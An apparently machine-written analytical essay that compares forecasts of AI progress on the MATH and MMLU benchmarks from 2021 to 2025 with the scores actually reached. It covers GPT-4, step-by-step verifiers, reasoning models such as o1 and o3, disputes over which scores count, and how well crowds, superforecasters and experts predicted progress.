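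OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on MMLU questions that had been machine-translated into other languages. In most of the 26 languages tested, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 scored higher than Chinchilla, which held the record in June 2022, had scored in English.

It is hard to say where the gain came from because OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore could not separate the effects of size and training text the way DeepMind had when it compared Chinchilla with Gopher. OpenAI checked for test questions in the training data by searching for exact matches to three random 50-character strings from each question. This method catches copied questions but can miss reworded ones.

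The company had a better way to forecast GPT-4 than anyone in the contest. It trained much smaller models by the same methods and fitted a curve to their results:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

*C* is the computing power used in training, *L* is again the loss, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss by fitting this curve to models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power. OpenAI made similar predictions for HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, leaving out the 15 hardest and sorting the rest into six levels of difficulty. These predictions were good at most levels, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. OpenAI published no such predictions for MMLU or MATH, and acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict.

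### Two scores on MATH

OpenAI's table of academic results for GPT-4 covers seven benchmarks but not MATH. The MATH record came from a separate OpenAI project, which *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) described two months later. The researchers were studying the weakness that Steinhardt's group had noticed in Minerva: a model often produces a correct solution among its many attempts, but majority voting fails to pick it.

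They first trained GPT-4 on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. Then they had it solve MATH training problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers, and trained it on those so that it would write each step on its own line. The resulting model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Lightman and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer:

| Method of choosing | Score | Problems solved out of 500 |
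|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 348 |
| A checker trained on final answers | 72.4% | 362 |
| A checker trained on individual steps | 78.2% | 391 |

The first checker learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. For the second, people read GPT-4's solutions and labelled each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. This checker learned to estimate the probability that a step was correct, and it scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities, so a single doubtful step can greatly lower the score. A solution with ten steps, each given a 99% chance of being correct, scores 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If one of those steps is given a 30% chance instead, the score drops to about 27%.

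Labels were expensive, so the researchers mostly had people label solutions that the current checker rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. They chose these because the checker had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In smaller experiments, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

The contest counted 69.6% instead of 78.2% because the higher score relied on a checker trained partly on MATH test problems. Lightman and colleagues had added 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems to the 7,500 training problems, making 12,000 labelled problems, and kept the other 500 for scoring. Hypermind's rules allowed any training that did not use the test set, so Steinhardt disqualified the higher score and settled the question at the majority-voting score, which needed no checker.

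The checker had not trained on the 500 problems used for scoring, so 78.2% was still a fair estimate of the system's accuracy on unseen problems. The rule was stricter than necessary here, but a forecaster could reasonably have relied on it.

The ruling made little difference to how well Steinhardt's forecast did, since 78.2% would also have been close to the middle of it, at about the 64th percentile. It mattered more for the Hypermind crowd, whose renewed median was 64.1%, because it reduced the crowd's error from 14.1 points to 5.5.

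The 69.6% score also has some sampling error because it comes from only 500 problems. If these were a random sample of the test set, the score on all 5,000 would probably have been between 66% and 73%. GPT-4 would have scored lower on a current competition paper. On 84 recent problems from the AMC 10 and AMC 12, with 100 solutions to each, voting got 32.8% and the step-by-step checker got 53.2%. MATH includes many easier problems, so the gap doesn't show that the model had memorised answers.

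### How close the forecasts came

The table compares the median forecasts for June 2023 with the results. Hypermind appears twice because its forecasters predicted the June 2023 scores in 2021 and again in 2022, after Minerva.

| Forecast | MATH (result 69.6%) | MMLU (result 86.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73%, 3.4 points too high | 82%, 4.4 too low |
| Metaculus crowd, July 2022 | 74%, 4.4 too high | close to 82%, about 4 too low |
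| Hypermind crowd, renewed 2022 | 64.1%, 5.5 too low | 72.5%, 13.9 too low |
| Hypermind crowd, original 2021 | 21%, 48.6 too low | 63.4%, 23.0 too low |

The crowd's original MATH forecasts had now proved too low for every date. The record was already 17.6 points above the 2021 median forecast for June 2025.

Both results were well inside Steinhardt's wide forecasts, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The MATH figure roughly matches the percentiles he published in advance. He had put 66% at his 33rd percentile and 73% at his 50th, and the result of 69.6% is about halfway between.

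The MATH result of 69.6% fell within the range of Hypermind's renewed forecast, and Steinhardt thought this forecast did better on MATH than his own. Its median was further from the result, but its distribution was narrower, so it could put more probability close to the result. Steinhardt had put 17% of his probability between 66% and 73%, or about 2.4% per point. A bell curve centred on 64.1% with a standard deviation of 7 points would have put about 4.2% per point near the result.

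The MMLU result was far outside the renewed distribution, and a miss like that loses many more points than a narrow forecast gains. If the crowd's MMLU forecast was a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, its logarithmic score would be about 0.5 higher than Steinhardt's on MATH and about 5 lower on MMLU. The crowd could have avoided the miss, since Steinhardt had publicly called its MMLU median too low four weeks before the forecasts closed.

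Metaculus forecasters kept updating after July 2022. The final forecast that Metaculus shows for MATH had a median of 76.3%, with half its probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. It was further off than the July 2022 forecast, despite the extra information. Some forecasters may have expected the 78.2% to count. For MMLU, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* shows a final median of 86.6%, which was almost exactly right, but anyone updating after March 2023 could look up GPT-4's score.

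### Were Steinhardt's reasons right?

An accurate forecast can come from bad reasoning, so Steinhardt also checked his list of possible improvements to Minerva. The table compares his July 2022 guesses in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* with his later estimate of what had raised the MATH score.

| Change | Guess in 2022, in points | Estimate in 2023, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Better balance between model size and training text | about 4 | +4 |
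| Larger model | about 2 | +5 |
| More general training text | not listed | +2 |
| Better written-out reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | +8 |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better choice among solutions | 8, perhaps up to 25 | none that counted |

The estimates add up to 18 points, while the actual gain was 69.6 − 50.3 = 19.3. The 1.3-point difference hardly matters, since the individual estimates are much rougher than that. Steinhardt didn't know how large GPT-4 was or what text it was trained on.

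The 8 points for written-out reasoning are the least certain. Lightman and colleagues trained GPT-4 on its own correct solutions only to get the format they wanted. Steinhardt suspected that this had also improved its mathematics, because a similar technique had raised another model's score from 74% to 82% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. He may have relied too heavily on that result, because MATH is a different and harder test.

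His estimate also doesn't account for the part of MATH's training set that OpenAI said it had mixed into GPT-4's original training data. The contest allowed this, and the effect was probably small, since the same kind of material had helped Minerva little.

Steinhardt attributed a loss of one point to GPT-4's smaller set of mathematical text, 1.5 billion tokens compared with Minerva's 26 billion. He hadn't considered that a new record-holder might be worse than the old one in some respects. But he wasn't sure of the loss, because the smaller set may have been cleaner and GPT-4 may already have been trained on many mathematical papers.

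His guess about choosing among solutions was better than the official result suggests. He could easily imagine a gain of 8 points, and the step-by-step checker added 8.6. He had doubted that anyone would build an effective checker for problems as varied as those in MATH, but OpenAI built one by paying for hundreds of thousands of labels.

For MMLU, he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models. Other improvements he had listed, such as writing out steps and looking up facts, did not contribute to the 86.4% score. He concluded that an obvious improvement can go unused for a year because nobody tries it on a particular benchmark, and that companies may use effective training tricks they never report.

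His trend calculations also came out well. He had guessed that progress on MATH would slow to 60% of its earlier pace, and by the correct monthly rate it slowed to about 59%, though the close match was partly luck. On MMLU he had expected a slowdown to 75%, but there was none. If scores had kept rising at the old 1.2 points a month for the 15 months after Chinchilla, they would have reached 85.5%, less than a point below GPT-4's score.

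### Steinhardt's ranking

Steinhardt reviewed the results that summer and ranked five sets of forecasts. He put the Metaculus crowd's first, slightly ahead of his own, followed by those of a separate tournament's AI experts, then those of its superforecasters, and finally Hypermind's.

He gave Metaculus a very small edge because its forecasts were slightly higher than his, and he had underestimated MMLU by more than he had overestimated MATH. But on MATH, his median was a point closer to the result than Metaculus's.

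The other tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, held in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other global risks, and tried to change each other's minds where they disagreed. Their forecasts typically dated from July in the initial stage and October in the final stage. They also forecast the best scores on MATH and MMLU, but only for 2024 and 2030, so the June 2023 results could not settle those questions.

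Steinhardt used the Metaculus crowd's forecasts as a substitute for the actual June 2024 scores. On 2 August 2023, the crowd's medians for June 2024 were 88.9% for MATH and 90.2% for MMLU, both higher than either XPT group's. He looked at the probability the crowd gave to the 2024 score being above each group's 95th percentile. If a group's forecast were perfect, that probability would be 5%.

| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
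|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | about 25% | about 50% |
| XPT experts | about 15% | about 30% |
| Steinhardt | about 7% | – |

The 50% means that the Metaculus crowd's central forecast was by then around 90%, a score the superforecasters had considered very unlikely for 2024.

Even so, a calibrated forecaster would not get exactly 5% on this test every time. The Metaculus crowd had an extra year of news, including GPT-4, and some years bring more progress than others. If the later forecast is itself calibrated and uses everything the earlier forecaster knew, the 5% has to hold on average. This limits how often the later probability can be as high as some value *q*:

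$$\Pr(\text{later probability} \ge q) \le \frac{0.05}{q}$$

The limit is 10% for *q* = 50%, so the superforecasters' MMLU figure would be unusual for a calibrated group. The limit is 33% for *q* = 15%, so the experts' MATH figure could easily be bad luck.

The test also uses only the top of each distribution. A forecaster who put her 95th percentile at 99.9% every time would pass easily while giving almost no information. This doesn't explain the experts' advantage, though, because their 95th percentile was closer to their median than the superforecasters' was. Their median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but he did better on the test because his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%.

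Steinhardt also cited the superforecasters' initial forecast for MATH in 2024 as evidence against them. Its 95th percentile was 55%, less than five points above what Minerva scored that summer. The superforecasters may not have heard about Minerva in time. Some of the experts may have, in which case the comparison between the two groups partly reflects who knew about it. By the final stage the superforecasters had raised their forecasts a lot, and one participant cited Steinhardt's first review as a warning not to underestimate progress.

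The order of the last two places is the least certain, because Hypermind's crowd had been wrong about an actual result, while the superforecasters had so far only disagreed with a later forecast for a different date. Only the 2024 results could test the superforecasters' predictions directly.

### Old forecasts, anchoring and advance knowledge

The commenter who had asked whether Hypermind's figures included old, unrevised forecasts had taken part in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT. The MATH forecast gives some reason to doubt that old forecasts explain the error on MMLU. If many of the 2021 forecasts had remained in the average, they would have left a lot of probability around 21% and made the combined distribution very wide, but Steinhardt described it as narrow. Hypermind may have given recent forecasts more weight, but then old ones would have had little effect on the MMLU forecast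 either.

The commenter's other suspicion, that the record plotted on the page had pulled forecasts down, fits the numbers better. The crowd's MMLU median was only 5 points above the record, for a date 15 months after Chinchilla set it. That implies a gain of a third of a point per month, compared with an average of 1.2 points per month since GPT-3. But a crowd that knew little about language models might also have guessed a little above the last score, so the result is consistent with either anchoring or ignorance.

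The commenter had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result "many months before the public". This started an argument about insider trading. One reader thought prediction markets should encourage it, since their purpose is to produce accurate predictions. Another replied that OpenAI's employees and early testers had promised to keep its secrets, so trading on them would wrong OpenAI rather than the market.

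Only published scores counted, and at least one person knew of a much better model long before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI mentions a version of GPT-4 from 16 December 2022, three months before the release, so part of the apparent progress in March had been made earlier but not published. Excluding insiders from the question also left the best-informed forecasts out of the crowd's average. This can explain only part of the miss, because Steinhardt came within 4.4 points using public information.

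### Should forecasters trust the experts?

In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt had argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would probably have done worse than the Hypermind crowd. A year later, he thought experts had done better than generalist forecasters. He suggested two reasons: researchers who volunteer a forecast may be better at it than those who don't, and people try harder when they have to write down probabilities with a little money at stake than when they talk casually. He concluded that experts could be fairly accurate given some training and the right incentives, and said he would trust their formal forecasts more than their casual remarks.

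This is plausible, but the evidence for it is slight. Steinhardt noted that he had only two results. Both fell inside his 90% intervals. If the questions were independent, this would happen 81% of the time for a calibrated forecaster and 36% of the time for an overconfident one whose 90% intervals contain only 60% of results. The results therefore favour good calibration by little more than two to one. The evidence is weaker still because GPT-4 set both records, so a forecaster who was right about when a model like GPT-4 would appear had a good chance of being right on both questions.

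It is also unclear whether expertise or recent experience explains the better forecasts. Steinhardt had raised his own numbers because he had just watched the 2021 forecasts fail. The Metaculus crowd, which anyone could join, had the same warning and did about as well as he did.

### "Language models surprised us"

Ajeya Cotra argued more generally that most experts had underestimated language models and would probably do so again. She made the argument in "Language models surprised us", a 2023 essay on Planned Obsolescence that she drafted with the journalist Kelsey Piper. Her evidence came from the forecasting contests, AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, and statements by prominent scientists.

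The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once expected that building anything like a human mind would take hundreds of years. By 2023 he was saying that the speed of progress had caught him completely off guard, and he compared it to an oncoming tsunami. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a US Senate committee that ChatGPT and similar systems had surprised him and many others. As a grant-maker, Cotra had privately heard the same from many academics, who were struck by how well GPT-4 could program and reason.

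Such remarks show that some people who knew the field well were surprised, but not how common the surprise was, since researchers who had expected GPT-4 had less reason to bring it up. The contests also support only part of Cotra's case. Forecasters were badly wrong about June 2022, but the better forecasts for June 2023 were about right, and Cotra acknowledged that researchers had improved at predicting benchmarks. Her claim that experts were still too cautious after 2022 rested more on the surveys about practical tasks.

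Cotra expected another surprise mainly because of rising spending on training. Both groups in the XPT had predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. She thought a training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025, and that the extra spending would bring another large jump in ability.

Readers of the essay tried to explain why the XPT forecasts were so low. One found in the tournament's report that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters, but after the two groups talked, the experts lowered their forecasts by more than the superforecasters raised theirs. Another suspected groupthink, reasoning that tournament participants learn to defer to superforecasters, who usually do well. If Cotra was right about spending, the discussion moved the experts in the wrong direction. That complicates Steinhardt's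 hopes for formal forecasting, since the XPT was formal and paid, and its rules encouraged participants to explain their reasoning.

### Are forecasts of AI biased in general?

The contest covered only a few benchmarks, so the misses might not reflect a general tendency to underestimate AI. Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy analyzed a larger set of AI questions, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) calculated where each result fell, as a percentile, in the crowd's final forecast. If a crowd has no bias and its intervals are the right width, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If it tends to underestimate progress, too many will be high.

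Over all 69 questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias in either direction. A standard statistical test could not tell the percentiles apart from an even spread. But when he split the questions into four groups, the errors went in different directions:

| Subject of the questions | Direction of the error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Crowd expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Crowd expected too much |
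| Number of research papers | Crowd expected too much |
| Economic measures, such as technology companies' market values | Crowd expected slightly too much, but within the range of chance |

The overall lack of bias therefore came from opposite errors averaging out, and it depended on how many questions of each type Open Philanthropy had happened to ask. The benchmark result agrees with what happened on MATH and MMLU. In one statistical comparison, benchmarks differed clearly from each of the other groups, but in another, the difference from the economic questions was less certain. A Metaculus employee asked whether the pattern would persist in new questions or was an accident of this set.

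Prieto saw problems with a natural interpretation, that AI was improving quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lagged behind. The number of papers posted in six months depends partly on conference deadlines. Some of the questions about computing power concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest lacked the graphics chips used to train AI. His finding that forecasters expected too much computing power therefore doesn't contradict Cotra, who was talking about how much companies would spend on a single model.

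None of the large misses resembled Minerva's appearance on the last possible day. Prieto judged that they were not near misses and saw no obvious common cause. When the crowd's forecast was too high, the result was more likely to be below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

The crowd was also not very accurate. It averaged 0.70 on a logarithmic scale where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's numerical questions. It beat the even spread on about 70% of questions, which is less poor than it sounds because, as the Metaculus employee pointed out, even a perfect forecast can often lose to an even spread. Someone who knows the exact odds for the total of two dice beats an equal bet on all 11 totals only two-thirds of the time, because the rarer totals sometimes come up. Many of the AI questions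 had also closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual on Metaculus and makes a question harder.

Forecasts made well ahead of the date were no less accurate than later ones, and having more forecasters on a question did not improve accuracy. Prieto thought that adding people may no longer have helped because each question already had between 25 and 100. If the same was true of Hypermind's 60 to 70 forecasters, a larger crowd would not have improved the MMLU forecast.

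Most of the questions Prieto analysed came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. Since then, forecasters have also sometimes overestimated benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 88% for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The actual best score was 81%.

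## June 2024 and June 2025: the last two target dates

By 30 June 2025, the best scores developers had published were about 98.2% on MATH and 93.3% on MMLU. In 2021, the crowd's median forecast for MATH on that date was 52%.

These figures are reconstructed from developers' own reports, because neither Steinhardt nor Hypermind appears to have published results for 2024 or 2025. Hypermind had set aside $12,000 in prizes for the 2025 forecasts. If it paid the prizes, it must have decided on scores, but those don't seem to be public. Metaculus ran parallel questions that closed on 29 June 2025, but it still hadn't settled the MATH question in October or the MMLU question in November.

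### The records in June 2024

The best-documented MATH score from before the June 2024 deadline is 87.9%. In *MACM*, Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) obtained it that April with GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. They had the model play three roles: a "Thinker" proposed facts that followed from the problem, a "Judge" accepted or rejected each one, and an "Executor" worked out the answer once the Judge decided there were enough facts to solve the problem.

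In one of their examples, a point E lies inside a square ABCD with sides of 13, at a distance of 5 from corner A and 12 from corner B. The task is to find its distance from side AD. Because 5² + 12² = 13², the triangle ABE has a right angle at E, so the distance is 5 × 5/13, or about 1.9. When the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the question directly, it got the relationships between the points wrong.

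GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.8% without the three roles and 80.1% with a vote among five solutions. Even with the roles, it scored only 62.7% in geometry, compared with 98.0% in number theory.

Lei and colleagues describe this as a test on the entire dataset, but they appear to have used a sample. Their percentages for the seven subjects are consistent with 313 right answers to 356 problems, about 50 in each subject, and 313/356 rounds to their overall score of 87.9%. With a sample of that size, the score is uncertain by three or four percentage points either way.

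The true record was probably slightly higher. Google reported about 91% for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that was specialised in mathematics and chose among many sampled solutions. In March 2025 Metaculus showed 91.1 beside its MATH question, which is consistent with Google's figure, though the site didn't label the number as a result or a forecast. The safest estimate for June 2024 is 88% to 91%.

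For MMLU the range is 88% to 90%. The upper end is the score Google announced for Gemini Ultra, its largest model in December 2023. The model wrote out its reasoning and sampled many answers to each question. *Gemini* (2023) reports 83.7% for the same model on the traditional test with five solved examples, less than GPT-4's 86.4%. The lower end is the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released ten days before the deadline. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and scores, lists it at 88.3%.

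The MMLU score had risen by at most four points in a year, after rising 19 the year before. The MATH score had risen by about 20 points for the second year running.

### Models trained to reason

The next big gain on MATH came less than three months after the 2024 deadline. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which scored 94.8%. Barnett's separate Metaculus question on the best MATH score before 2025 resolved at 94.8%.

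OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, is rewarded for doing well, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Minerva had learned to write out its working mainly by imitating mathematical text, whereas OpenAI used this training to improve o1's working. o1 learned to correct its own mistakes and to drop an approach that was failing.

Correcting mistakes helps a lot on long problems. A model that gets each step right 92% of the time solves 51% of eight-step problems. If it also corrects three-quarters of its mistakes, it gets each step right 98% of the time and solves 85% of the problems (0.98⁸).

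OpenAI found that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. Developers could therefore raise scores after training by letting a model think longer. Majority voting also raised scores after training, but it only chooses among separate attempts, while a model with a longer chain of thought can correct earlier mistakes within the same attempt.

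The effect was largest on hard problems. OpenAI tested its models on the 2024 papers of the AIME, the contest that supplied some of the hardest problems in MATH. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, solved an average of 1.8 problems out of 15. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved an average of 11.1. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised that to 12.5, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring system raised it to 13.9. These papers were new in 2024, so the result is also some evidence that o1 hadn't simply memorised the answers to MATH, which had been online since 2021.

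By April 2025 OpenAI had released two successors, o3 and o4-mini, which hold the reconstructed records for the last target date. The table gives selected scores from *simple-evals*. "High" means the model was set to reason for longer.

| Model | Trained to reason this way? | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | No | 76.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | No | 87.1% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high | Yes | 97.9% | 86.9% |
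| o4-mini, high | Yes | 98.2% | 90.3% |
| o3, high | Yes | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The small model o3-mini scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on MMLU but 21 points higher on MATH. Careful reasoning helps less when a question depends on obscure facts, and small models tend to store fewer such facts.

The table also includes GPT-4.5, an ordinary language model that scored 87.1% on MATH. The crowd's median of 52% for June 2025 would therefore have been 35 points too low even without reasoning models such as o1 and its successors.

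OpenAI's table lists no dates for individual scores, and the company stopped updating it in July 2025. Since both record-holders came out in April, their scores very probably appeared before the deadline. Another developer may have published a higher score on MATH, but it could have been at most 1.8 points higher.

### Which scores should count?

Hypermind's rules seemed adequate when the best MATH score was 6.9%. By 2024, several ways of measuring the same model could give very different results.

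The dispute about calculators began in August 2023, when *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* reported MATH scores for GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run Python programs. The model scored 69.7%, compared with 42.2% for GPT-4 without code, and 84.3% when it also used code to check its answers.

Someone who had helped collect the human scores for MATH objected that using code defeats the purpose of a test of problem-solving. He pointed out that a comment from early 2022 had specified a no-calculator rule for the Metaculus question about the best score before 2025. He did not object to calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams its questions come from allow them.

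Others replied that a calculator running on the same hardware as the model is hardly a separate tool, and that a language model could in principle contain its own calculator. He answered that a human brain can also be seen as a computer, yet everyone understands what "no calculators" means on an exam.

He was right about what the benchmark was for, but Hypermind's rules contained no such ban. Whether scores obtained with code count has little effect on how the 2021 forecasts look. The 84.3% score came too late for June 2023. For June 2024, a judge who rejected both code and Google's 91% could still use GPT-4o's 76.6%, which is more than 45 points above the crowd's median. By 2025 the question hardly mattered, because OpenAI switched off all tools for the scores in its table, even though the newest models could run Python while they reasoned.

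A harder problem is that OpenAI tested o1 and later models on MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems from the 5,000-problem test set. In 2023, OpenAI had held back these same 500 problems for scoring and added the other 4,500 to the training data for its step-by-step checker. Steinhardt disqualified the resulting score of 78.2%. If OpenAI also trained o3 or o4-mini on those 4,500 problems, the same ruling would exclude their scores, but its use of MATH-500 doesn't prove that it did.

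The subset also makes the top scores hard to tell apart. o3's standard score of 97.8% and o4-mini's 98.2% differ by two problems out of 500, and chance alone could move a score of 98.2% by about a point in either direction. OpenAI had already written in September 2024 that the best models did so well on MATH that the benchmark was no longer useful for telling them apart.

Differences in prompting could affect scores far more than chance. GPT-4 without code scored 42.2% on MATH when researchers gave it only the problem, and 52.9% when Google showed it four solved examples. OpenAI got 69.6% with extra training and voting. Models with the same name can also differ greatly in ability. *simple-evals* lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 58.5% on MATH, while *HARP*, which introduced a harder set of competition problems in December 2024, lists it at 86.5%. On the new problems, it scored 58.1% overall and 9.6%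 on the hardest of six levels. A 2024 model could therefore score in the high eighties on MATH and still fail many school competition problems.

Most of these differences can be resolved by taking the highest score, as the rules required. That favours whoever puts the most into sampling and prompting, as it had with Minerva. It also means that the records of 2022 and 2025 measure different things, because Minerva's 50.3% required 64 solutions per problem, whereas OpenAI's scores for its reasoning models come from single answers.

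MMLU had a different problem, which was that some of its official answers were wrong. In June 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that about 6.5% of the questions contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or a question too unclear to have a single right answer. Suppose a model knows everything and matches the key on faulty questions only as often as blind guessing would. It would score

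$$93.5 + 0.25 \times 6.5 \approx 95.1\%$$

This is less than two points above o3's 93.3%. The real limit could be a little higher, because a model can often guess what an unclear question was meant to ask, or may have seen the faulty answer key during training. Either way, the last few points on MMLU are a poor measure of how much a model knows.

### Four years of forecasts

The table shows the median forecasts beside the results, using the reconstructed results for 2024 and 2025. A dash means the forecaster made no forecast for that date or the figure isn't available.

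| | June 2022 | June 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MATH** | | | | |
| Hypermind crowd, 2021 | 12.7% | 21% | 31% | 52% |
| Hypermind crowd, renewed 2022 | – | 64.1% | – | – |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | – | 73% | 80.7% | – |
| Metaculus crowd, July 2022 | – | 74% | 83% | 88% |
| Result | 50.3% | 69.6% | 88–91% | 98.2% |
| **MMLU** | | | | |
| Hypermind crowd, 2021 | 57.1% | 63.4% | – | – |
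| Hypermind crowd, renewed 2022 | – | 72.5% | – | – |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | – | 82% | – | – |
| Metaculus crowd, July 2022 | – | close to 82% | 88% | 93% |
| Result | 67.5% | 86.4% | 88–90% | 93.3% |

The 2021 forecast for MATH had its largest error in points in June 2024, when it was 57 to 60 points too low. In June 2025 it was 46 points too low. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the crowd's median forecast of 52% for that date could have been at most 48 points too low. The error was 96% of that maximum, so the smaller error in points was not an improvement.

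Measuring the error in years avoids this problem. The record reached 50.3% in June 2022. A straight line between the crowd's medians for 2024 and 2025 reaches that score around the end of May 2025, so progress was about 2.9 years ahead of the forecast.

The later results are above every median the crowd gave, so its forecast has to be extended. Its medians imply that the ratio of right to wrong answers would grow by a factor of about 1.95 each year between 2022 and 2025, ending at 52/48, or 1.083. If that growth had continued, the crowd's curve would have reached a score *s* after

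$$t = \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{s/(100-s)}{1.083}\right)}{\ln 1.95} \text{ years from June 2025}$$

The June 2025 score of 98.2% means 54.6 right answers for each wrong one, which gives *t* ≈ 5.9. The crowd's curve reaches that score in the spring of 2031.

| MATH, 2021 forecast | June 2022 | June 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in points | 37.6 | 48.6 | 57–60 | 46.2 |
| Largest possible error | 87.3 | 79 | 69 | 48 |
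| Share of the largest possible error | 43% | 62% | 82–87% | 96% |
| Years ahead of the forecast | 2.9 | 3.1 | about 4 | 5.9 |

The last figure is the least reliable because it depends on extending the curve by six years and on a handful of problems in a set of 500. Still, the forecast clearly fell further behind each year, and about half of the final gap was already there on the first target date.

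The record had passed the crowd's median forecast for 2025 by May 2023 at the latest, more than two years early. Steinhardt had found it wild that a system might solve 80% of MATH by about 2028. GPT-4 did so using code in August 2023, and if Google's figure is right, a model specialised in mathematics did so by mid-2024.

Only the first two of the 2021 median forecasts for MMLU are available. Gopher passed the June 2022 forecast about six months early, and Chinchilla passed the June 2023 forecast about 15 months early. These are large errors for forecasts one and two years ahead, but less than half the size of the errors on MATH.

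The forecasts from July 2022 did far better. For June 2024, Metaculus's medians were 5 to 8 points too low on MATH and at most 2 too low on MMLU. Steinhardt's own median for MATH was 7 to 10 points too low, though the result fell below his 95th percentile of 97.5%. For June 2025, Metaculus's median was within half a point on MMLU but 10 points too low on MATH, at 88%. That is a large miss so close to 100%, because a score of 88% means getting about one problem in eight wrong, and the best system got about one in 55 wrong.

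Metaculus's 93% forecast for MMLU had struck people as high. In the comments under *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, one reader estimated that reaching it would take roughly 41 times GPT-4's computing power. The share of MMLU questions that models got wrong had fallen from 72.1% for RoBERTa, an early language model, to 30% for GPT-3.5 and 13.6% for GPT-4. Over the same span, by the reader's estimates, the computing power used in training had grown about 13,000-fold. If the error rate falls by the same proportion with every doubling of computing power, cutting it from 13.6% to 7% takes about 44 times as much, which is close to the reader's figure. OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power it used for o3, so nobody outside the company can say whether the extrapolation was right about that as well as the score.

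### The 2022 tournament, scored

The June 2024 scores also settled the predictions of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Steinhardt had been able to judge only by comparing them with later forecasts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
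|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the scores, and the superforecasters were further off every time, as Steinhardt had predicted. But neither group did as badly as the 2021 Hypermind crowd. If the percentages are the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, the MATH and MMLU results fell inside both groups' 90% intervals. The participants had the advantage of forecasting in 2022, when most of them could have known about Minerva.

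Although the experts led on AI, specialists forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions that had answers by 2025. On average, individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change. The rule did well because many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, but on MATH its forecast would have been about 40 points too low.

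The participants weren't too cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

### A survey that overshot on coding

By the end of 2024, some forecasters had come to expect very fast progress. The newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict how far AI would get in 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks:

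| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

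The forecasters were too optimistic only about SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that scores usually climb quickly once models start making progress on a benchmark, as they had on MATH. Others noted that developers were competing for this score. Both arguments were sensible, but the median forecast of 88% was ambitious. The many models Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single system would have had to do slightly better than all of them combined.

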